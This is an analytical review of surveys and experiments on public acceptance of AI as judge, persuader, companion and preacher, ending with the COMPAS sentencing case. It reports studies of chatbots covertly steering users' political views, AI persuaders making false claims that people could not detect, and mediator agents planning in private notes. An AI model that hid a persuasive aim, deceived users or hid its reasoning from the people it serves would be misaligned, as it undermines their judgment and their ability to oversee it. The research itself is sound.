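Some people probably rejected these uses because they dislike AI in general, since 12% don't want it to forecast the weather. But that can't explain most of the 73% who rejected it for faith or the 66% who rejected it for love. Jury selection is the closest item on the list to deciding a verdict, but it is an odd substitute for one because many American courts already use computers to draw jurors' names at random.

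Pew also asked people to imagine that they liked a local candidate's speech and then learned that AI had written it. This is close to the test that Sandel's groom suggested, of whether help would still be welcome if people knew about it. Learning this would make 71% think less of the candidate. If a doctor told them about a promising treatment and they learned that it came from AI, 45% would feel worse about what the doctor had told them.

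Respondents who thought AI posed high risks to society gave their main reason in their own words. The most common reason, given by 27% of them, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy. Half of all respondents expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5% expected it to make people better at it.

A Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026 distinguished between AI that decides and AI that assists in health care tasks, which the option "no role at all" doesn't do. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 26% would let AI translate for a patient on its own, 52% wanted a human to do a final review, and 12% wanted no AI. For decisions on insurance claims, 5% would let AI decide alone and 46% wanted it to have no part. Many Americans who accept AI in medicine therefore want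 something like a reserved decision, with a person having the last word.

Americans may be unusually wary. In the June 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of 24 other countries. That comparison covers only general concern, so it can't show whether people elsewhere would also keep AI out of faith and love.

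### Predicting what people will accept

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, tried to find out what makes a use unacceptable. They drew up a list of 100 ways to use or treat AI, from drafting office emails to launching nuclear weapons. The 589 American participants matched the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each saw 12 items from the list and ticked any of five qualities that applied: the use is risky, benefits someone, is dishonest, is unnatural, or reduces accountability. They then rated how acceptable it was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). These are some of the average ratings, with the percentage of people who ticked each quality:

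| Use | Acceptable (1–7) | Risky | Benefit | Dishonest | Unnatural | Less accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI sets criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91 | 20 | 39 | 50 | 62 |
| Romantic relationship with an AI robot | 1.89 | 42 | 11 | 26 | 97 | 12 |
| Relying on AI to decide how to vote | 2.11 | 67 | 20 | 34 | 41 | 63 |
| AI judges in small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 68 | 26 | 25 | 50 | 67 |
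| Relying only on AI to find and select a partner | 2.65 | 75 | 26 | 29 | 61 | 29 |
| Relying on AI for spiritual guidance | 3.03 | 33 | 27 | 12 | 73 | 20 |
| Relying on AI for emotional support in a crisis | 4.25 | 37 | 62 | 4 | 58 | 20 |

Eriksson and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a use's rating from these ticks. For personal uses, it starts at 3.90 and adds 2.72 times the share of people who see a benefit. It then subtracts 1.59 times the share who ticked unnatural, 1.16 times the share for dishonest, 1.04 times the share for risky and 0.11 times the share for reduced accountability. For spiritual guidance, this gives 3.90 + 0.73 − 1.16 − 0.14 − 0.34 − 0.02 = 2.97, very close to the actual 3.03. For relying on AI to decide how to vote, it gives 2.63, but the actual rating was 2.11. People may object to handing over a vote for a reason outside the five qualities, though with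 only about 70 raters per use, the gap could also be chance.

To test the general approach, the researchers fitted a formula to 99 of the uses, predicted the average rating of the one left out, and repeated this for every use. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation in average ratings. With only risk and benefit in the formula, the figure fell to 69.6%, so people seem to consider more than good and bad results. Reduced accountability barely affected ratings of personal uses but clearly lowered ratings of uses by organizations, including courts. This fits the philosophers' demand that someone be accountable for a verdict.

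The 91.4% probably overstates the support for the theory. The same people ticked the qualities and gave the ratings, and someone who already dislikes a use may tick every bad quality. Eriksson and colleagues therefore recalculated the ticks so that people who accepted a use and people who rejected it counted equally. The five qualities then predicted 46.6% of the variation. That is still a lot, but people who call a use "unnatural" may sometimes mean little more than that it is unacceptable.

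### If AI did the job better

These figures don't show whether people object in principle or only for now. Pew came closest when it asked whether AI would ever reach a point where respondents would trust it to make important decisions for them. In 2025, 54% said no, down from 63% a year earlier, and 33% weren't sure.

In their working paper *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard used a survey to separate the two kinds of objection. They asked 2,357 US adults to rate jobs from a list of 940 occupations. Participants rated each job twice, first with AI as it was at the time and then with an imagined AI that did the work better than people and at lower cost. Participants also answered questions that measure moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for something is wrong whatever its benefits. The Harvard Business School AI Institute summarizes the paper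 in *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

Friis and Riley found that the public supported automating 30% of occupations with the AI of the time, and 58% if AI were better and cheaper. Most resistance to automating jobs such as clerk or transportation planner therefore seems provisional. Another 12% of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, stayed off limits because people thought it morally repugnant to automate them. For the remaining 30% or so, even a superior AI didn't win the public's support, but most people wouldn't call automation morally repugnant.

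These are shares of occupations, not of people or jobs, so a small occupation counts as much as a large one. The economist Alvin Roth's blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) quotes the paper's total of 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation. That is enough to show a pattern across 940 occupations, but not to establish where any single one falls.

The design also relies on people accepting the premise that the machine is better than a human. Someone who doesn't believe a machine could ever be safe with a toddler will still say no, and the answer will look like a principled objection. This may be part of what happened with childcare. In Eriksson and colleagues' study, 86% of raters called a childcare robot risky, compared with 33% for spiritual guidance. The refusal to automate the clergy is more likely to be principled, because fewer people seem to worry that the machine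 will make a dangerous mistake.

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans to choose between three equally accurate AI systems that reasoned differently. One couldn't explain how it reached its answers. The other two explained themselves truthfully, but one used reasoning that could feel foreign, while the other reasoned as a thoughtful, informed person would. A clear majority chose the humanlike reasoner for five of the 16 tasks, including bail or parole decisions, advice on a moral dilemma and choosing military targets. People leaned toward the foreign reasoner for checking investment risk or flagging credit card fraud, and toward the system that couldn't explain itself for the weather.

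The descriptions were not neutral, since few people would choose "foreign" over "thoughtful" and "informed". Still, participants wanted something other than correct answers in bail decisions, as Tasioulas would expect. But all three options were AI systems, so the result doesn't show that people want a human judge. If they want humanlike reasoning and an honest explanation, a better AI might provide both, and their objection would be provisional.

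### Reasons people give

Interviews give a better idea of why people object. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public in 2024 about who should get a scarce donor kidney. Each participant chose between two invented patients at a time, explained the choices, and then said whether AI could help medical professionals decide. Thirteen thought it could be useful, and 17, including many of those 13, wanted caution and a good deal of human oversight.

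Those in favor hoped that AI would be impartial. Some distrusted their own judgment, for example because they were parents and favored patients with children. One participant wanted the computer to do "the cold math" so that a person could follow its answer without guilt. Susienka thinks a judge ought to feel the weight of a life-changing decision, but this participant saw relief from that weight as a benefit of AI.

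Some of those against worried about errors and bias against marginalized groups, which are provisional reasons. Others feared the loss of empathy, and one said the "scariest" thing would be an AI that no longer saw a person's life as having value. That reason could be principled or provisional, depending on whether a machine could ever have empathy. The participant didn't say, and most people have probably never needed to decide.

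Four participants also changed their minds during the conversations about what should count in choosing a patient, and six said they were unsure of their judgments. A survey that allows ten seconds per question records people's opinions before they have had time to reconsider or doubt them.

### Wording and use

Nearly one in three US adults consider spiritual advice from AI as trustworthy as a pastor's, according to a poll by Barna, a research firm that studies Christianity in America, and the church technology company Gloo. In Pew's survey, by contrast, only 11% wanted AI to have any role in advising people about their faith. Opinion may have shifted between the two surveys, but the wording could explain much of the gap, since someone who trusts neither pastors nor chatbots can call them equally trustworthy.

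Wording can also change which uses of AI people object to most. In Pew's survey, opposition was strongest for faith, ahead of love. But Eriksson and colleagues' participants found relying on AI for spiritual guidance more acceptable than relying on it to find a partner. Pew asked about AI "advising people about their faith in God", while "spiritual guidance" might include a meditation exercise. The matchmaking item also described someone relying on AI *exclusively*, which would put off people who are happy to use a dating app.

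People's stated views on AI can differ from their use of it in either direction. In Pew's 2025 survey, 36% wanted no AI in mental health support. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that one in ten adults were using chatbots for emotional support in February 2026. These may be different people, but approval and use can also differ within one group. Barna's *Practicing Christians are Adopting AI Rapidly* reports that nearly half of practicing Christians would trust AI with their spiritual growth, but questions about faith are among their least common uses of it. A Barna press release, reprinted in 01net's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians*, reports that 73% of practicing Christians worry that AI will cause people to lose their faith. Barna's head of research, Daniel Copeland, says the use and the fear are "pointing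 in different directions".

Low use of AI doesn't prove that people are averse to it. Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% say they do. Many of the rest may not have looked for election information, or may have found it elsewhere.

### Repugnance that faded, and some that grew

The economist Alvin Roth calls a transaction repugnant when some people want to take part in it and others want to stop them. His 2007 article *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* collects cases in which views of what is repugnant have changed. The medieval Church condemned lending money at interest, but mortgages are now respectable. Many Americans in the early nineteenth century thought life insurance put a price on a human life or was a bet on a death, but by the end of the century people considered it responsible for a husband to buy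 it.

Repugnance can also grow. Many Europeans once paid for their passage to America by selling several years of their labor in advance, and the law now forbids such contracts. Repugnance varies by place, too. Californians voted in 1998 to ban the sale of horse meat for people to eat, while French butchers kept selling it.

People sometimes stop objecting to a practice when it is arranged differently. Nearly every country bans the sale of kidneys. But if a wife can't donate to her husband because their blood types don't match, many countries let the couple swap kidneys with another couple in the same position, a practice Roth helped to organize. No one is paid, and few people object. Human review may similarly make AI more acceptable, since far more of Pew's respondents accepted AI translation with a person checking it than without.

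Familiarity might also make AI less repugnant to people. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with experience of a particular use nearly always rated it as more acceptable than others did. But people who approve of something are also more likely to try it, so this doesn't show that trying it changed anyone's mind. Surveys of young Americans are evidence against a simple effect of familiarity. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT. Yet Yam and colleagues found that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI in medicine to worsen patients' health rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026.

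### Whether aversion is a reason

A business can treat public aversion to AI as a fact about its market. In *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs*, Riley advises companies to consider where the public most values a "personal touch" before they automate. The Harvard Business School AI Institute recommends "carefully framing AI as augmentation rather than replacement". Both recommendations are about avoiding resistance, and they would be equally useful to a company whether or not the resistance was justified.

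The bioethicist Leon Kass gave repugnance more authority. In a 1997 argument against human cloning, he said that disgust can express a wisdom people are unable to put into words. That may sometimes be true, but people have felt just as certain about things they were wrong to condemn. In a 1958 Gallup poll, 4% of Americans approved of marriages between Black and white people. A majority's disgust was no reason to forbid those marriages, so anyone who cites disgust at AI has to explain why this case is different, and their argument would then depend on that explanation rather than on the disgust.

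Under Walzer's theory, a poll showing that people want no AI in some part of life isn't itself a reason to keep AI out, because the theory is based on what a good means to people, not on which policies they favor. Pew asked whether AI should have a role, which is a question about policy. Asking people what they think a confession or a vow is for would be more useful for applying Walzer's theory.

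It also matters whose life the answer concerns. Dworkin distinguished people's preferences about their own lives from their preferences about other people's, and thought only the first kind should count when a government adds up what its citizens want. Pew's question about faith combines the two. Some of the 73% may mean that they wouldn't take religious advice from a machine, while others may mean that nobody should. The first group can choose not to ask for it, and the second has no right to stop a neighbor who finds the advice helpful from using it.

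Courts and governments are different because citizens have to share them. If 60% of Americans want AI to have no role in decisions about how to govern the country, that is a good democratic reason not to give it one, just as majority opposition would be a good reason not to make any other change to how the country governs itself. Even here, a majority can't settle everything, because a defendant has a right to a fair trial whatever most people want.

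Aversion can also matter because of its effects. A congregation that can't take a machine's sermon seriously will get little from it, and a court can't settle disputes peacefully if the losers refuse to accept its verdicts. But an exclusion based on these effects is provisional, even if everyone who feels the aversion calls it a matter of principle. If a legislature reserved sentencing for human judges only because voters disliked AI sentencing, that reason would disappear once voters got used to the idea.

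## Experiments with AI judges, persuaders, companions and preachers

A survey can show that people dislike the idea of an AI judge, but rarely what they dislike about it. In an experiment, researchers can change one detail at a time, show each version to a random group of people and see which details matter. They can also give AI and people the same task and compare the results.

### Whether an AI judge seems fair

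Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked whether ordinary people think a machine's judgment is less fair than a person's. They gave a large sample of Americans short stories about a 25-year-old named John Smith. In one, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens. In another, police have found four pounds of marijuana in his car and he is asking for bail. In the last, he waved a gun during a robbery at a bank teller, who died of a heart attack, and he faces five to fifteen years in prison. John loses in every story, and in the robbery case he gets the full fifteen years.

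Chen and colleagues randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. In the versions where people could follow it, the decision-maker used a flowchart, so John could work out how much each factor had counted. The stories described the human and the algorithm as equally competent.

Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer. But a hearing made the algorithm seem fairer too, even though John was only speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. Reasoning he could follow also made it seem fairer. When the AI judge offered a hearing or a clear decision and the human judge didn't, people rated the two about equally. This comparison is realistic because many courts can't give everyone a proper human hearing, as with the immigration appeals decided in ten minutes, and a machine could hear everyone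 at length.

The gap in ratings seemed to come mostly from a belief that human judges are more accurate and thorough, and less from a belief that they understand John better or let him have his say. If so, most of the objection should disappear once people see that the machine is accurate. But the offenders Mandeep Dhami worked with wanted a human judge even if it meant more mistakes.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. Participants had just read that the algorithm was highly accurate, so those who rated it as less accurate evidently didn't believe this. Others may have disliked the AI judge for a different reason and marked it down on every question. Participants were also judging a stranger's case, and might have felt differently about their own.

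A court can also seem fair without being fair. It could probably raise its ratings by holding hearings that had no effect on its decisions. Tasioulas and Susienka would object to such a court no matter how highly the public rated it.

### Models and federal judges on the same cases

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) compares AI and human judges by reusing an earlier experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The judges read different versions of the case, which varied in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. On a strict view of the law, precedent should affect the result but sympathy for the defendant should not.

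Posner and Saran, of the University of Chicago Law School, gave the same case to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy didn't, while the reverse was true for the human judges. They tried to instruct the model to decide more like the human judges, with little success.

A Washington Post column, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, points out that the result shows either the judges' fallibility or their "superior wisdom", but the experiment doesn't show which. If the judges were favoring defendants they liked, the model was fairer. If they were showing mercy where the law was too harsh, the model lacked something that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think a court needs. The experiment also gives only a rough idea of how strongly sympathy affects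 judges, because its 31 judges were spread over four versions, or about eight per version.

*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a blog post about the paper, concludes that AI should support human judges because it cannot, by its nature, replicate something in human judgment. Posner and Saran say that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the post and that they edited it lightly. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. It shows that one model ignored sympathy under the instructions they tried, and developers could train another model to take sympathy into account.

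In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran compared a newer model, GPT-5, with 61 federal judges on different versions of one case. The Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes the case, in which a driver gives a friend a lift and the friend is hurt in an accident. The versions differed in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a firm rule or a looser standard. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, compared with about half the time for the judges.

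This is strong evidence that a model can apply law to a tidy set of facts, and OpenAI has released more capable models since. It is also awkward for Tasioulas, because judges who get the law wrong half the time are failing at congruence with it. The judges may do better in real cases, where lawyers argue the law before them and a mistake hurts someone. Posner himself doesn't expect AI to replace human judges soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

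Sentencing is harder to test because nobody knows the right answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) uses the judges' average sentence as a benchmark. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did. The study treats this as a sign that models can sentence more accurately than judges.

But a program can easily be closer to a group's average than the group's members typically are. Suppose five judges sentence the same man to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. Their average sentence is 6 years, and they are on average 2.4 years away from it. A program that says 7 years is only one year away. If the man deserved 3 years, though, the program is further from the right sentence than three of the judges. The study therefore can't show that the models' sentences are just. It is better evidence that the models are consistent, which is what Sunstein wanted from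 them.

### AI against champion debaters

Researchers studying elections have mostly tested how well AI persuades people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the largest contest so far between AI and skilled human persuaders, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

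In the main studies, people rated how far they agreed with a position on British policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text message with an AI model or a person, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic. The table gives each group's effect compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved people than human partners did.

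| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the human persuaders a good chance against the AI, but none did better than its average. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid time to research them, and could win up to £1,000. Most then came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

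The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

Among those claims, false ones were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied. For someone with a procedural view of elections, in which citizens must use their own judgment, this is more troubling than the size of the effect, because people can't judge 37 claims in 15 minutes if they can't tell which are false. But they couldn't pick out the human persuaders' false claims either, and some of the models were more accurate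 than the human persuaders. The result also suggests limiting how much and how fast a campaign's chatbot can write, a milder remedy than a ban.

In a separate study, the researchers gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. They compared the AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for that charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. So AI can change what people do as well as what they tell researchers, at least when it costs them less than a pound.

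### How long persuasion lasts

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, most of the effect had worn off. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

More of the persuasive effect remains after shorter periods. In an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and others, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) tested a chatbot that argued for immigration, and 57% of its effect remained after five weeks. A conversation in the last weeks of a campaign could therefore still affect a vote, though one from the previous winter probably wouldn't.

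AI models have also shifted voters' support for candidates, which may be harder to change than opinions on the policies in these experiments. In a study described in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), AI models talked to voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and moved them several times as much as a typical political advertisement does.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

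Hackenburg's participants were paid to listen to a political argument, and few voters would do so unpaid. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, therefore tested what might happen if an ordinary chatbot had a hidden political aim. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group got a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two got an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single conversation with an AI that openly tried to change their minds.

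Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the one open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to argue about politics.

Only the open conversation worked, which is reassuring because covert influence seems the most sinister kind. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets around their judgment by deceiving them. The covert chatbot gave reasons but hid its purpose, so it comes closer to manipulation than the open one and is harder to defend on a procedural view.

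One percentage point can still decide a close election. In the earlier example, Rivera beat Cole by 502,500 votes to 497,500. If every Rivera voter used a chatbot that covertly favored Cole, and 1% of them switched, 5,025 votes would move and Cole would win by 5,050. This assumes that everyone on one side uses the same chatbot, and that a choice of president is as easy to change as an opinion on one economic policy. But a company with a very popular chatbot could come closer to this scenario than any newspaper has, and voters would have trouble noticing.

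The experiment is also less informative about campaigns, which can text voters and start the argument themselves rather than wait for a subject to come up. Voters may not reply. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that people in both the United States and Britain saw outreach meant to persuade them as less acceptable and more of a threat to their freedom. It also made people in Britain less willing to take part. Americans were less willing too, but that result could have been due to chance.

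The persuasion experiments support rules for particular uses of AI in campaigning, but they offer little support for keeping it out altogether. Voters should know when a chatbot is run on behalf of a campaign, and someone outside the company that makes a popular chatbot should be able to check whether it favors one side.

### AI as a mediator

AI can also help people agree with each other. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system called the Habermas Machine. They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought political decisions get their legitimacy from free and equal discussion.

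Members of small groups in Britain each wrote down their opinion on a divisive question. A language model used these opinions to draft several statements that the whole group might accept. Another model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose a winner. The members then criticized that statement, and the system revised it.

More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Groups were also less divided after the process than before.

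A preference of 56% to 44% is modest, and the mediators were not professionals. More importantly, the system optimizes for approval, which is only a proxy for common ground. A vague statement might win approval because everyone can read their own opinion into it. Tessler and colleagues found that the revised statements took account of minority criticisms, which is some evidence against this worry. The members could also reject whatever the machine wrote, so even someone who wants to keep elections free of AI has little reason to object to the process.

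Later research gives the AI mediator a more active role. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), AI agents hold conversations to gather people's views on how to govern AI. Each agent has a participant's answers to an earlier survey and keeps private notes in which it can "make plans and test beliefs". For the experiment with human participants, the researchers instructed the agents not to manipulate, deceive or threaten anyone. A group can read and reject a draft statement, but it can't see what an agent is planning, so it has to trust whoever wrote the agent's instructions.

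### Companion chatbots and loneliness

The experiments on relationships mostly measure loneliness. The best known is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial with 981 participants by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use a chatbot by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and separately to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

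People who spent longer with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialized less with other people, and tended to be more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random but let participants choose how long to use it, so lonely people may simply have had more time and more reason to talk to it. The result therefore can't show that chatbots make people lonely, though it is often quoted as proof. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it also can't show how they would have felt without one.

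The effects of the assigned conditions are better evidence, and they were mixed. People assigned to talk about personal matters became slightly lonelier than people who could choose any topic, but tended to depend less on the chatbot. People who used voice seemed to do better at first than people who used text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reported a more positive result. Every day for a week, participants said how lonely they felt before and after talking to a chatbot. They felt less lonely after every session, and the relief was greater than they had predicted. But loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, so the chatbot probably didn't cause the longer decline. The analysis covered only people who completed all seven days, so it may have left out some who quit because they disliked the chatbot.

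A newer trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), comes closer to showing how a companion affects the rest of a person's social life, because its control group used no AI. It assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion program, or playing word games. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's relationships or social health. People who wanted more social contact tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with family and friends.

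An AI companion can make someone feel better for an evening, and light use doesn't seem to damage an ordinary adult's friendships. But four weeks is very short compared with a marriage or a childhood, and nobody in these trials grew up with a companion that never sulks or leaves, which is the case that might justify limits. Testing that worry would require following young people for years, and researchers couldn't ethically assign some of them to grow up with AI companions.

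Even a perfect result would not answer the philosophical objection, because a companion could end someone's loneliness without loving them. A lonely person can learn from the trials what to expect from a companion, but not whether feeling loved is enough.

### Robot preachers

*Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) draws on the theory that people are more convincing when they act on what they say. For example, someone who says that a blue mushroom is safe to eat is more convincing after eating it. Fasting and celibacy may do the same for clergy, because few people would put up with them for a faith they didn't hold. A robot gives up nothing, so the researchers expected believers to find it less credible. This resembles the argument that a sermon is partly testimony.

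Their first study took place at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar has preached since 2019. Mindar looks like the deity of mercy and always gives the same 25-minute sermon. A human preacher spoke in the next building. The researchers stopped 398 visitors as they left either building, paid them 1,000 yen (about $8) to answer questions, and invited them to give some of it to the temple. The share who gave something was 80% among those who had heard the human and 68% among those who had heard Mindar.

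The visitors had chosen which building to enter, though, and the sermons were different. Only 39% of Mindar's audience believed in God, against 62% of the human preacher's. The gap in donations remained when the researchers adjusted for religious belief, but the two audiences could have differed in other ways.

Jackson and colleagues therefore ran a better-controlled study at a Taoist temple in Singapore. They randomly chose whether a robot or a human would preach each day, and both gave the same sermon from the *Tao Te Ching*. The 239 visitors rated the robot 1.15 points less credible than the human on a five-point scale. On the robot's days, visitors also rated the temple as less credible, gave about 27% less of the five Singapore dollars they had earned, and were less likely to agree to hand out flyers for the temple.

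This is the strongest of the three studies, but it lasted only two weeks. The researchers randomized days, not visitors, so one or two unusual days could have affected the result. They also didn't follow up with visitors, and someone who gave two dollars less that afternoon may have been just as devout the next week. The claim "undermines religious commitment" therefore goes somewhat beyond what they measured.

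In the last study, 274 Christians read the same sermon online, written by Jackson. The researchers told some of them that a preacher had written it and the others that AI had. Readers rated how committed to their faith they would feel after hearing the sermon. The rating was 6.41 out of 10 among those who believed a preacher wrote it and 5.41 among those who believed AI did. The author's credibility was rated 7.55 by the first group and 4.40 by the second. Because everyone read the same words, the differences must come from what they believed about the author.

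Readers' answers suggest that AI seemed less credible mainly because it seemed to have less of a mind. If so, its credibility could grow as people come to see it as having more of one. Unlike Mindar, which can't answer questions, current chatbots can discuss a believer's doubts at length, and some users already credit them with thoughts and feelings. The Catholic rule about who can give absolution wouldn't change, because it doesn't depend on how credible the priest seems.

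The results give a temple or church a practical reason for caution, whatever its doctrine. In Singapore, the robot's low credibility also made the institution that used it less credible. A church that uses AI to save money on sermons may lose more than it saves if its members conclude that it doesn't mean what it preaches.

### Performance, acceptance and whether AI ought to do it

Some of these experiments test whether AI does a job well. Posner and Saran's models applied the law, Hackenburg's changed people's minds, and Tessler's wrote statements that groups accepted. Others test whether people accept AI doing the job. Chen and colleagues gave John Smith the same result whoever decided, and Jackson's readers saw the same sermon, so any difference in people's responses could come only from the decision-maker or the author. The companion trials mostly measure how users feel, which depends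 partly on how well the AI does the job and partly on whether they accept it in that role.

The experiments give some support to the idea that who does a thing matters more in some parts of life than in others. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI could persuade people who hadn't been told they were talking to it, and they note that labeling messages as AI-generated hasn't made them less persuasive in other research. Jackson's sermon lost much of its force when readers thought AI had written it. The difference may be because a sermon depends partly on the preacher believing it, while an argument about taxes can be good or bad whoever makes it.

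These experiments can't show whether it *ought* to matter that a human does the job. Jackson's results could mean that readers recognize something true about religion, or that they have a prejudice later generations won't share. Good performance also can't show that AI should have the job, unless performance is all that the job is for. Volokh takes that view of courts, and his opponents reject it.

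Experiments can discredit bad reasons for reserving a task for humans or for giving it to AI. A legislature that reserves sentencing for human judges because it thinks they follow the law more faithfully now has evidence against that belief. When believers know that an AI wrote a sermon, there is also evidence against a company's claim that it will serve them as well as a preacher's. But even if future trials found that an AI court made fewer mistakes than human judges and that most defendants thought it fairer, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would still object that no defendant could ever sit in judgment on the machine.

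## Observed uses of AI in courts, politics, relationships and worship

Researchers set the conditions in the experiments with temple robots and persuasive chatbots. Courts, governments, companies and churches have also used AI for their own purposes, sometimes with consequences that no researcher could ethically cause, such as prison sentences. But these cases seldom have a comparison group, so it is hard to know what would have happened without the AI. Journalists are also more likely to write about a chatbot that misleads a believer than about one that answers correctly, so the cases are better evidence of how AI can go wrong than of how often it does.

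### COMPAS and the sentencing of Eric Loomis

The best-documented court case began with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin. According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him, the judge received a background report that included his scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that assesses an offender's risk of committing another crime.

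COMPAS uses an offender's criminal file and an interview to compare the person with similar offenders in its data. It produces scores from 1 to 10 for three risks, which are reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. All three of Loomis's scores were high. The report warned that the scores weren't meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community" and ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, his history and the risk scores. Loomis got six years in prison and five more under supervision.

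Loomis objected that he couldn't check the scores because the company kept its formula secret, that the scores described groups rather than him, and that they took his sex into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments. It replied that he could check the 21 answers about his record that came with the scores, that the judge had also considered other factors, and that taking sex into account made the predictions more accurate.

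The court, however, barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. Judges must also give other reasons that would independently support the sentence. Any report with COMPAS scores must include a warning to the judge that the formula is secret, the scores rely on group data, there are concerns about race, no study has tested the program on Wisconsin's population, and its makers didn't design it for sentencing.

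These limits are hard to apply. A judge may use the score to assess whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but for someone like Loomis the alternative is prison. The judge is therefore also using the score to help decide whether to imprison him, which the court said judges may not do.

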